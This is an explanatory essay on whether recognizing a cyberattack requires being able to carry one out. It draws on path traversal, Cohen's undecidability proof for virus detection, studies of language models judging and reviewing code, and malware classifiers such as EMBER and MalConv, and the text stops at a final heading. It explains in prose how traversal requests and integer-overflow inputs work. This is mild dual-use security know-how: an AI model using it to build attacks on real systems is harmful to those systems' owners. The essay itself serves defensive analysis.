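# Does Recognizing a Cyberattack Require the Ability to Carry It Out?

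## What recognizing an attack and carrying one out each involve

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or tamper with it, without the owner's permission. Much of defense is recognizing attacks, which includes noticing that one is under way, identifying its type, finding the software flaws that would let one succeed, and explaining how one works. Existing practice gives mixed evidence on whether a person or program can do all this without also being able to attack. Security teams have long run penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which defenders break into their own systems to find out where an attacker could get in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI agents, which are language models that run tools and commands in a loop to complete a task. But ordinary antivirus scanners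 detect malicious files every day without being able to write them.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Recognizing an attack" covers several different tasks, and "requires" can mean at least three things. One small example is enough to distinguish them.

### A flaw in a profile page

The example comes from MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public list of common software weaknesses. A social networking site keeps each member's profile in a separate file in one folder. When a visitor asks for Alice's profile, the program takes the name "alice" from the request, adds it to the end of the folder's address, and sends back whatever file is there. The programmer meant visitors to open only files in that folder, but nothing in the program enforces this. Operating systems treat two dots and a slash as an instruction to go up one folder, so a visitor who replaces the name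 with a few of these, followed by the location of another file, gets that file, which in MITRE's version is the system's password file.

Security people call this path traversal, or directory traversal. It is an old and rather embarrassing mistake. *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*, a May 2024 alert from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported 55 such flaws in the government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers had used. Some were used in attacks that affected hospitals and schools.

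The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid. The request with the upward steps in it is an exploit, which is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden effect. An exploit can be a program, but CSTA's *Exploit*, a glossary entry for computer science teachers, also includes plain data and sequences of commands. Here the exploit is a single line of text. A request that fetches only one harmless file from outside the folder is a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that the vulnerability is real. For other kinds of flaw, the demonstration is often just a crash.

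Suppose the attacker now uses the password file to log in. The unauthorized activity inside the system is an intrusion, and any program the attacker leaves there to do harm is malware. Malware does what its author intended, whereas a vulnerability is usually a mistake in software that somebody wrote in good faith. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in which each entry, called a CVE, has a number and a brief description. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. The profile page is imaginary and has no CVE, but the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-41773* records a similar, real flaw. It is a path traversal flaw in Apache HTTP Server, a widely used program for serving web pages, and the developers patched it in 2021.

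### Four kinds of recognition

A simple filter in front of the site can detect the attack on the profile page by searching each incoming request for the two dots and the slash, and raising an alarm when it finds them. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, lists this kind of pattern under "attack signature". The filter holds no information about which files are worth stealing or where they are, and it raises the same alarm whether the attack succeeds or fails. MITRE rates such filters as only moderately effective: they may not cover every route by which input reaches the program, attackers can garble a request so that the filter misses it but the site still processes it, and they block some legitimate requests.

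Recall is the share of real attacks or flaws that a detector reports, and a false positive is a report of an attack or flaw where there is none. Recall alone is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness because it doesn't count false positives. Suppose the site receives a million requests in a day and 100 of them are traversal attempts. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags one innocent request in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false positives, and only about 8% of its alarms are real.

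Another detector for the same attack needs no knowledge of attacks whatever. It raises an alarm whenever the profile program opens a file outside the profile folder. Whoever writes that rule has to know what the program is for, and nothing else. (It has a price: the alarm sounds only once the attacker has got through.)

Classifying an attack means identifying its kind, either broadly or specifically. CISA and the FBI distinguish the class of flaw, which has a CWE number, from the individual flaw in a particular product, which has a CVE number. The Apache flaw belongs to CWE-22, the same class as the profile page flaw. A person or program classifying attacks has to know the categories and how to tell them apart, such as whether a request tries to reach files outside a permitted folder or puts a database command into a search box. For malware, the categories are usually families of related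 programs. Classifying an attack doesn't obviously require the ability to create a new one of the same kind.

Judging code is harder because there may be no attack to look at. The reviewer must decide from the profile program alone whether it is vulnerable. For the version above, the reviewer has to follow the visitor's input from the request to the point where the program opens a file, and notice that the program never checks it. MITRE also gives versions with inadequate checks. One deletes only the first upward step from the visitor's input, so an input with several still works. Another requires the path to begin with the permitted folder, but a path can begin there and then move up out of it.

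The most natural way for a reviewer to see that these checks fail is to think of an input that gets past them, which is already a good part of an attack. This is where recognizing an attack comes closest to being able to carry one out. But a reviewer can also reach the same verdict by applying a rule. MITRE advises programmers to let the system work out a file's final location before checking it, and both faulty programs check the raw text instead. A reviewer who knows only that rule can reject both without imagining an attacker. That reviewer will also reject some programs that break the rule but are safe for another reason, so avoiding attack reasoning may add false positives here rather than reduce recall.

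Explaining an attack means saying which of the programmer's assumptions fails, what the attacker gains, and what change would stop it. The practical test of an explanation is whether a repair based on it works. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns against "patching the exploit", that is, blocking one way of using a flaw and leaving its root cause in place. This seems to have happened in the Apache case, where the developers' first fix was incomplete and the remaining problem received its own CVE. They had a working example of the attack and had presumably understood it, but they needed an explanation that also covered its variants.

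### What the attack demands in addition

To carry out an attack, an attacker first needs a reachable target that has the flaw in a usable form. Apache's 2021 notice about a flaw in its web server shows how restrictive this can be. The flaw existed in only one version of the server. Requests for files outside the public folder succeeded only where the administrator had not applied a particular protective setting to those files. To run commands on the machine as well as read files, the attacker needed another feature to be switched on. Attackers did find such machines and exploit the flaw, but a defender can judge the faulty code correctly without knowing whether any vulnerable server is within reach.

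CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, scores these conditions separately. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), its fourth version has one entry for where the attacker has to be (for example, anywhere on the network or physically at the machine), another for the protections the attacker has to get past, and another for whatever else must be true of the target before the attack can succeed.

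The attacker must next write input that works. On the profile page, this means getting the number of upward steps right, naming a file that exists, and writing the input in a form that survives any filtering. The attack also has to work reliably, and how hard that is varies greatly with the kind of flaw. CSET points out that exploits for simple web flaws often take only a few lines, and that programs in the languages common on the web tend to recover from errors, so an attacker who gets it wrong can try again. Flaws in how a program handles memory, which are typical of software in lower-level languages such as C, are harder to exploit reliably. The attacker may have to arrange the contents of the target's memory beforehand and restore the program to working order afterwards.

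Protections also make attacks harder to carry out. Address space layout randomization, for example, shuffles where code and data sit in a program's memory, so an attacker cannot rely on knowing their locations. As CSET notes, such protections do not appear in the vulnerable code. Someone who has understood the flaw by reading the code may therefore still have to study the running program before an exploit works. IEEE, the engineering association, describes turning a proof of concept into a reliable exploit as technically demanding in itself, since attackers must often chain several smaller weaknesses together.

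How much harder it is to carry out an attack than to recognize it therefore depends on the flaw. Anyone who can explain the attack on the profile page can nearly perform it. A memory flaw in a web browser might take only a paragraph to explain, but exploiting it still takes serious engineering. Studies that use simple web flaws will therefore tend to make the two skills look more closely linked than studies that use memory flaws, even if the people or models tested are the same.

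### Three meanings of "requires"

The strongest claim, which we can call the constitutive reading, is that recognition consists partly in attack ability, the ability to produce an attack that works against a real target. On this view, a reviewer who says that the profile program is vulnerable but could not break into it has not fully recognized the vulnerability. The reading has some appeal because the CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness that "can be exploited", but this definition requires only that somebody could exploit the weakness, not that the person judging it could. The program also requires "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists before it gets a CVE, but not a working attack.

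One clear case of a person or system that reliably recognizes attacks but cannot produce them would refute the constitutive reading. For detection, the filter on the profile page comes close to being such a case. The reading is more plausible for judging code and explaining attacks, so it needs to be tested task by task. The inability must also be genuine. A language model trained to decline to write exploits is not a counterexample, because it may still be able to write them.

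A weaker claim is that the two skills are distinct, but nobody can learn to recognize attacks without also learning to carry them out. The filter is not evidence against this claim, because its author did the learning. AI companies tend to believe something similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) states that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some dual-use capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. A learner, human or machine, would refute the claim about learning if its recognition improved with training while its attack ability stayed the same. If its attack ability merely lagged behind, that would weaken the claim without refuting it. Claude Opus 5 is an example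 of this weaker evidence, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as close to the company's strongest cyber model at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them.

The most modest claim is that defenders who can't carry out attacks can still recognize them, but less well. This is probably what most practitioners have in mind when they recommend that defenders learn to attack. Zhuo and colleagues argue for a version of it. They say that efforts to find vulnerabilities do poorly at predicting how attacks will actually happen, and that defenders who can attack would do better. A fair comparison in which defenders with and without attack ability did equally well, including on hard cases, would count against the claim. Such a comparison is difficult to arrange because people who can attack have usually also seen more attacks and know more about computers in general, and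 either could account for a better score.

Zhuo and colleagues want to confine attacking agents to closed test environments and use what those agents discover to train separate, defensive-only agents for release. If that can work, the released defender does not need the ability to attack, although the agents whose discoveries it was trained on had that ability. Defense as a whole could therefore require offense even if no individual defender needs to be able to attack.

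### Having seen attacks and being able to make them

Exposure to attacks means having seen examples or descriptions of them, in training or in experience. It is different from the ability to carry them out, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating the two as the same. An analyst who has read ten thousand suspicious requests may never have written an exploit. Conversely, a competent programmer who has never heard of path traversal, but knows what two dots and a slash do, might look at the profile program and work out the attack in a minute. Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing examples of exploits from a language model's training material does not remove its ability to devise them, because many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works.

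If a malware detector fails without a large collection of malware to learn from, it needs exposure to attacks, but the failure doesn't show whether it needs any ability to carry them out. If a model still spots flaws after its developers have removed every exploit from its training data, it doesn't need exposure to exploits to do so. The model may well still be able to attack, but confirming that would take a separate test.

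This question matters in practice for language models because developers are considering whether to filter exploit material out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of filtering on weapons science in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Screening requests is an awkward alternative because the same request for a proof of concept can come from someone testing a defense or someone building an attack, as *CyberDualEval* (2026) notes. Before they remove the material, developers want to know how much worse their models would become at detecting attacks, classifying them, judging code and explaining what went wrong.

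## Whether checking is easier than making, in theory and in language models

One argument that defenders don't need the ability to attack is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Many people who can't solve a hard sudoku can tell whether someone else has solved it correctly. If recognizing an attack is a kind of checking, and carrying one out is a kind of finding, then recognition should be easier, and a person or program could recognize attacks without being able to carry them out.

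The general claim that checking is easier than making holds up well, but only some recognition tasks are checking in this sense. Language models are also often worse at checking than one would expect from the argument.

### An exploit as a certificate

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, makes precise the claim that checking is easier than making. Suppose we want to know whether any setting of a logical formula's 1,000 true-or-false variables makes the formula true. There are 2^1000 settings, and every known method takes impractically long on some formulas. But if someone supplies a setting that works, anyone can confirm it by substituting the values. The setting is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that the answer is yes.

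NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P versus NP is the question of whether every such problem can also be solved quickly. It is still open, though nearly all computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

Looking for an exploit has the same form. Given a program, a maximum input length, a maximum running time and a rule about what the program must not do, the question is whether any input within those limits makes the program break the rule. An exploit is a certificate that the answer is yes. A reviewer who receives the malicious request for the profile page can send it to a copy of the site and see which file comes back, without knowing how anyone thought of it. Security teams rely on this when they run a proof of concept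 to confirm a bug report.

An input that triggers a memory flaw can be much easier to check than to find. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) analyzed code from seven language models with a tool built around Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Many of the C programs reserved memory for n whole numbers, at four bytes each, without checking the size of n. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product 4n wraps around to zero when it reaches 2^32. If n = 2^30 + 1, then 4n is 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there. Finding such an n takes some thought or a solver, but one multiplication is enough to check it.

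A certificate of this kind proves something about the code, but not necessarily about any target. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of the flaws in running programs, and six caused the predicted misbehavior. Python 3.12 blocked the seventh, a path traversal flaw. Four of the six were memory faults in a test program, which is far from a usable attack.

Checking also requires a rule to check against. A crash is easy to recognize, but whether a page that displays a member's birthday breaks a rule depends on what the site's owner intended, which computation alone can't determine.

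### One input against all inputs

The argument so far covers a defender who already has the exploit, but a reviewer judging code usually doesn't. An attacker needs only one input that breaks the rule. A defender who declares the code safe is making a claim about every input, and harmless examples can't prove it because there are too many inputs to test. A request of just 100 bytes can take 2^800 forms, which is more than 10^240. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that fails a security test certainly has a flaw, but one that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried.

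Safe programs sometimes have certificates too, in the form of proofs. If the profile program works out a file's final location before checking it, a short argument covers every possible request. This is why reviewers can often rely on rules. But nobody knows how to supply a short proof for every safe program, and most theorists doubt that one always exists.

The contrast also appears in language models. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested models on 103 correct programs, which they had to prove correct, and 103 buggy ones, which they had to refute. When weaker models replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, performance fell more on the proofs of correctness than on the refutations. This would be expected if refuting a program takes one bad case and proving it correct takes an argument about all cases. However, the weaker models also more often wrote proof code that failed basic checks, so part of the drop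 may come from difficulty with the proof language.

The checking argument applies much better to detecting an attack in progress. The malicious request is the certificate, and the detector does receive it, though unlabeled and mixed in with a million innocent requests. The detector can test these requests one at a time. The alarm that sounds when the profile program opens a file outside its folder tests each request as the site runs it.

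A defender examining suspected malware has the whole program and must predict what it will do. A well-known negative theoretical result applies to this task.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen began the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect others, meaning that it changes them so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. His short proof that no program can detect all viruses appeared earlier, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984).

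Suppose somebody has written a perfect virus detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program infects other programs and "not a virus" if it doesn't. D is itself a program, so other programs can contain a copy of it. One such program, C, runs D on C's own text and then does the opposite of what the output predicts. If the output is "virus", C exits and infects nothing. If the output is "not a virus", C infects another program.

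D must output either "virus" or "not a virus". If it outputs "virus", C never infects anything, so D is wrong. If it outputs "not a virus", C infects something, so D is wrong again. Since D could be any detector, no perfect detector exists.

Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus behave identically. Suppose a program E could. Someone could then write two versions that each run E on the pair. If E outputs "identical", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If E outputs "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. E is wrong in both cases. Analysts who sort malware into families rarely need exact equivalence, so this result limits them less than it may seem to.

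The difficulty extends beyond programs like C that contain their own detector. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, a 2017 essay by Evans, derives the result from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. The derivation starts with any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files, which the computer later discards, so that P cannot infect anything. It then adds a step after P's end that infects a file. The combined program infects something if and only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem for every P, which Turing proved impossible.

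The same argument works for behavior other than infection. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, states the general result. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how their text looks. Any scanner can check whether a program's text contains two dots and a slash, but no scanner can decide, for all code, whether it returns a file from outside the profile folder for some request.

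Even here, a program with unlimited time can confirm every real flaw, because one input that breaks the rule is enough. It can run the first possible input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on, until it finds such an input. If none exists, the search goes on forever and never reports that the code is safe. Safety is a claim about all inputs, and no program can confirm it for every safe program.

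### What the proof leaves possible

None of this shows that a detector needs to be able to attack. Cohen's argument applies to every detector that is a program, including one that is good at writing viruses, so giving D that skill would not help it classify C correctly. The theorem rules out perfect recognition by any program, but it does not address whether imperfect recognition requires the ability to attack.

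A detector can be very good without being perfect. Cohen notes that any particular virus is detectable. His own sample virus put the number 1234567 on the first line of each file it infected, so a program that looked for that line would catch it. He also suggests that defenders might accept some false alarms and some misses in exchange for catching a large number of viruses. Evans points out that a detector can trivially avoid false positives by never raising an alarm, or avoid misses by always raising one. The proof shows only that a detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program, not how many such programs there are or whether anybody will ever run one.

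A detector can also return no verdict, or block whatever it cannot prove safe. The reviewer who rejects any profile program that breaks MITRE's rule works roughly this way.

The proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it either finished or repeated a state, but the number of states makes this useless in practice. Evans's example, a chip with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

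Cohen and Evans disagree about whether monitoring a program as it runs avoids the problem. Cohen says that detection is undecidable at run time as well as in advance. His earlier text explains why: a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, so the same action can be legitimate or not depending on what triggered it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that interrupts programs could not be perfect, and thinks the hard part is defining malicious behavior. They are answering somewhat different questions. Cohen wants to know whether a program is a virus, while Evans would be satisfied with stopping the forbidden act, which is often enough for a defender.

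### Generating, judging and criticizing in language models

Theorems about all possible programs are a poor guide to what a particular learner will find hard. People often find it easier to recognize something than to produce it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap between finding and checking to the distinction in psychology between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list. But a language model learns mainly by producing text, so recognition won't necessarily be easier for it.

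In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI developed a way to compare how well a model produces answers with how well it checks them. They separated generation (producing an answer), discrimination (saying whether an answer has flaws) and critique (pointing out a specific flaw in words). To put all three on one scale, they scored each by the quality of the answer it leads to. The generation score is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model produces two answers, and the score is the quality of the one its discriminator picks. For critique, the choice between the two answers depends on how severe the criticisms of each are. The gap between any two abilities is the difference between their scores.

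Suppose that a model answers correctly 60% of the time and produces two independent answers. Both are correct in 36% of cases, and exactly one is correct in 48%. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a score of 60%, and choosing perfectly gives 84%. A discriminator that picks the correct answer in three quarters of the pairs with exactly one correct answer scores 72%, which is 12 points above the coin toss. This difference is the generation-discrimination gap. A positive gap therefore shows only that the model chooses between its own answers better than a coin toss would, not that it judges more accurately than it answers.

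Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at judging answers than at producing them, except on tasks the models could not do at all. In summarizing texts, the models were better at telling that an answer was poor than at saying why, and this gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. In adding six-digit numbers, they were better at saying why an answer was wrong than at telling that it was wrong. Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation is not always easier than generation.

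Those models had been trained specifically to judge and criticize. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran a similar comparison on models given only instructions and a few examples, and found almost no advantage. They had each model produce several answers, then compared the quality of a random one with the quality of the one the model preferred. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. On trivia questions, 37% of the answers produced by LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, were right, but only 20% of the answers it chose were.

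*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared language models with people. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 matched or beat people at producing answers but trailed them at picking the right answer from a list. The paper is often cited for the idea that models generate better than they judge, but a model could fit this pattern and still be more accurate at picking answers than at producing them.

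Both papers tested models that are now old. The gap is smaller in newer models, but it has not gone away. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took math problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while leaving the final answer correct, for example by shuffling the steps or deleting an essential one. All nine reasoning models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they did much worse at grading the damaged solutions. GPT o1 recognized that something was wrong in 25.2% of them, GPT 5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. The 195 human participants solved 80.8% of their problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly.

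The explanation from Sun, Yeo and colleagues counts against the idea that being able to make something helps one judge it. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that their answer matched the one given, and then overlooked the bad step or invented a justification for it. When the final answer was also wrong, they caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions. In four open models, the researchers replaced the internal traces of the correct answer with those of an incorrect one, and many verdicts flipped. The models were thus relying on their skill at producing answers instead of checking the steps, which failed when a flawed solution reached the right answer. However, some of the flaws were debatable, and people did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step.

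*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compared different models and found that those that solve more math and coding problems also tend to spot more errors in them, though GPT-4o judged unexpectedly well. Still, judging well may not require a frontier model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models came within about 10% of frontier models in accuracy at grading competition proofs, though they contradicted themselves more often. With better prompts, one of them graded as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

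For AI agents, the main limit can be choosing a correct attempt rather than producing one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled every attempt on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for agents, and found that a perfect judge picking one attempt per task would score 98.9%. Ordinary model judges often gave good and bad attempts the same score.

### Models reviewing their own code

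Security researchers have run a version of this test in which a model writes a program with a flaw and then reviews it. Here, "making" means writing secure code rather than an attack, so these experiments can show whether a model recognizes flaws it failed to avoid, but not whether it could exploit them.

Blain and Noiseux returned 89 pieces of code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The Z3 solver had proved that each piece contained a flaw. The models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Asking for secure code in the first place had helped much less, reducing the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% on 50 prompts.

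Those figures overstate the reviewers' ability, because every program in the review test was flawed. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool used to select the flaws, and the models were not the strongest of their day. The 92% recall that *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports for two small open models on their own code is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

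In a stricter test, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed security-critical passages from real C and C++ projects and had coding agents fill them in. When an agent reproduced the known flaw, the researchers asked whether the new code contained any bugs, without mentioning security. An answer counted only if it named that specific flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 64.2% of reviews, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. When the researchers instead asked why the agents had written the code that way, about three quarters of the answers cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

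When they weren't asked to look for bugs, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A request to look for bugs is itself a small hint that there may be one. In ordinary work nobody gives that hint, so the review scores probably overstate how often these models would notice a flaw unprompted.

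The results look much worse when the test includes safe programs. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) collected programs from 12 models on 899 tasks and ran tests to find which working programs were insecure. On a sample of these programs, they compared several detectors at a false positive rate of 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, flagged 21% of the insecure programs. If 300 of 1,000 programs were insecure, the judge would flag 63 of them and 84 of the 700 safe ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

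This is partly because the flaw is typically something missing, such as a check the programmer never wrote, so there is no suspicious line to find. Conventional scanners, which look for dangerous patterns, flagged 18% at the same rate. Some of the security tests also enforced requirements that the task never stated and that no reviewer could reasonably guess.

The judge did better when it only had to compare programs. Given several programs for one task, some secure and some not, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a secure one 68% of the time, against 53% for a random choice. A smaller open model reached 77% with a less direct method. Rahman and colleagues measured how likely the model was to reproduce each program when instructed to review for security, and again when instructed to review for style. They treated code as suspect if the security instruction made the model much less likely to reproduce it.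 At the 12% false positive rate, this method flagged 32% of insecure programs, while the same model's yes-or-no verdicts flagged 27%. This resembles the gap between discrimination and critique, in which a model can carry more information about a flaw than its stated verdict shows. Very small models didn't benefit, and one with 1.5 billion parameters chose among its own programs slightly worse than chance.

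Models can also know about security but fail to apply that knowledge when writing code. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,382 questions about secure coding and separately on programming tasks. Models that knew more wrote more secure code, but all of them did better on the questions than at writing secure code. Models can also write insecure code even when they consider security as they work. In *SecReason* (2026), between 16.7% and 66.7% of the insecure programs on one benchmark, depending on the model, came with written reasoning that mentioned security.

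These tests are decent evidence that recognizing a flaw and avoiding it are different skills in a language model, even though stronger models tend to be better at both. They count against the general idea that a model good at either making or judging must also be good at the other. To find out whether the same is true of attacks, researchers have to compare bug finding with exploit writing directly.

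Refusals complicate any comparison between a model's ability to recognize attacks and its ability to write them. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which examined C and C++ code from several models, found that some refused to write certain programs because of security concerns, Llama 2 especially often, and that others described the steps without giving any code. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write it, so an evaluator who counts refusals as failures may understate the model's attack ability. To show that a model can't write an exploit, the evaluator needs failed attempts, ideally from a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse.

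## Malware classifiers that detect without being able to attack

Refusals don't complicate the case of a malware classifier, a program that takes in a file and returns only a score for how much the file resembles malware. A classifier can't write files, so if it detects malware reliably, it is a clear counterexample to the constitutive reading, which holds that the ability to attack is part of recognition.

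Malware classifiers do very well on standard tests, but it is less clear what they have learned, and much of it has little to do with whether a program is harmful.

### From a file to a verdict

In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released a classifier for Windows programs and its underlying data from 1.1 million files, so outsiders can follow each step. The classifier never runs a program. Software turns each file into a list of 2,351 numbers, called features. Some are plain facts, such as the file's size. Others record how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, how random the bytes look in different stretches of the file, and how many web addresses it contains. The list also covers the names of the Windows functions that the program calls. A formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots, and the list records what falls into each slot.

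Training used 600,000 of the files, half labeled "malicious" and half labeled "benign" (harmless). The learning algorithm built 100 small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. To judge a new file, the classifier adds up the trees' outputs and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model has fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and took three hours to train on a 2015 laptop.

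Somebody then has to choose the threshold score above which a file sets off an alarm. Anderson and Roth tested the classifier on 200,000 later files, half of them malicious. With the threshold at 0.871, it caught about 93% of the malicious files and flagged fewer than one in 1,000 harmless ones. With a lower threshold that allowed alarms on up to 1% of harmless files, it caught more than 98.2% of the malicious ones.

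Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. The stricter threshold catches about 930 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The looser one catches about 982 and raises about 10,000. Switching to the looser threshold would therefore catch about 52 more malicious files but add about 9,000 false alarms.

EMBER's features reflect what its designers knew about Windows files. Raff, Barker and colleagues tried to do without that knowledge in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Their classifier, MalConv, takes in the raw bytes of a file, up to about two million of them. It passes 128 learned pattern detectors over the file in blocks of 500 bytes and computes its score from the strongest response of each, because a single passage may be the only sign of malware. When Anderson and Roth retrained MalConv on EMBER's files, recall was 92.2% at the stricter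 false positive rate and 97.3% at the looser one, so the designers' knowledge added about one percentage point of recall. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) continues this line of work with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

Drebin, a classifier for Android apps, is simpler still. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (*Drebin*, 2014) collected 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and listed about 545,000 items that an app might contain, such as permissions, function calls and network addresses. Training gives each item a weight, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the items in it. In the FakeInstaller family of malware, which secretly sends expensive text messages, a function call for sending texts adds 1.12 to the score on average, permission to send them adds 0.84, and use of the phone hardware adds 0.57. Drebin detected 94% of the malware and wrongly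 flagged 1% of harmless apps. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so that rate means one false alarm for every two or three phones.

EMBER's successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is larger, with more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. A classifier of the same type as EMBER's reached a recall of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. The new dataset is also harder, so the lower recall doesn't mean that classifiers got worse. Anderson and Roth, who called their own dataset relatively easy, had counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, while Joyce and colleagues required five.

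The classifiers were much better at detecting malware than at the other tasks tested. One classifier sorted malware into 2,358 families and was right 68% of the time. Another labeled what the malware does, for example whether it is ransomware. When it applied a label, it was right only about 10% of the time, averaged over 92 labels, partly because many labels had few training examples.

### Learning to detect without learning to attack

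None of these programs seems to have a hidden ability to attack. An attacker can use a classifier's scores to guide changes to malware until it evades detection, but the attacker has to supply the malware.

Malware classifiers are also evidence against the claim that learning to recognize attacks requires learning to carry them out. When Raff and colleagues increased MalConv's training set from 400,000 files to two million, its accuracy on test files from an independent source rose from 88.1% to 94.0%, but it remained unable to carry out an attack.

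Someone defending either claim can reply that the classifier isn't really recognizing malware, or that the people who labeled its training files did the recognizing. Both replies have some merit.

### Packers, compilers and certificates

A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide their code, and ordinary software companies use them to protect theirs. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malware packed with another. The classifier learned to tell the packers apart, and classified everything packed with the first group as harmless and everything packed with the second as malicious.

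Commercial products make similar mistakes. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of the 613.

If packing no longer separates malware from harmless programs, a classifier may find another incidental feature that does. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained classifiers on different mixtures of files and looked for the features that mattered most. In the first mixture, all the malware was packed and none of the harmless programs were. The top feature in four of five runs was a four-letter string representing a few routine instructions from Microsoft's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. Packing had hidden those instructions in most of the malware. As they added packed harmless programs,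 the classifier switched mainly to traces of the digital certificates companies use to sign their software. Overall, 85 to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with what the programs do.

That figure is probably a little harsh. Mohammed and Zhang got the features from a simpler model that imitates the classifier and may miss subtler signs. A missing certificate is also a sensible reason to suspect a program, even though it isn't evidence of harm.

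The evidence on MalConv is more mixed. Raff and colleagues found that about 60% of the regions it relied on were in the file's header, which describes the file's layout, and only about 15% were in the program's code. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) traced about half of the influence on MalConv's scores to code, but in harmless files, about a quarter came from empty padding left by the compiler. That study used only 420 files and measured influence differently from Raff and colleagues, so the exact share for code is uncertain.

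Being able to attack wouldn't obviously fix these problems. The classifiers relied on incidental features because those features separated the two classes in their training data, so the most direct remedy is better data. When Aghakhani and colleagues added harmless programs from the same packers as the malware, error rates stayed fairly low. But when they left one packer out of training, the classifier flagged 83% of the harmless programs from that packer. And when they encrypted every program completely, the classifier couldn't separate malware from the rest at all. An expert malware author presumably couldn't have done so either without seeing the programs run.

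### Malware changes

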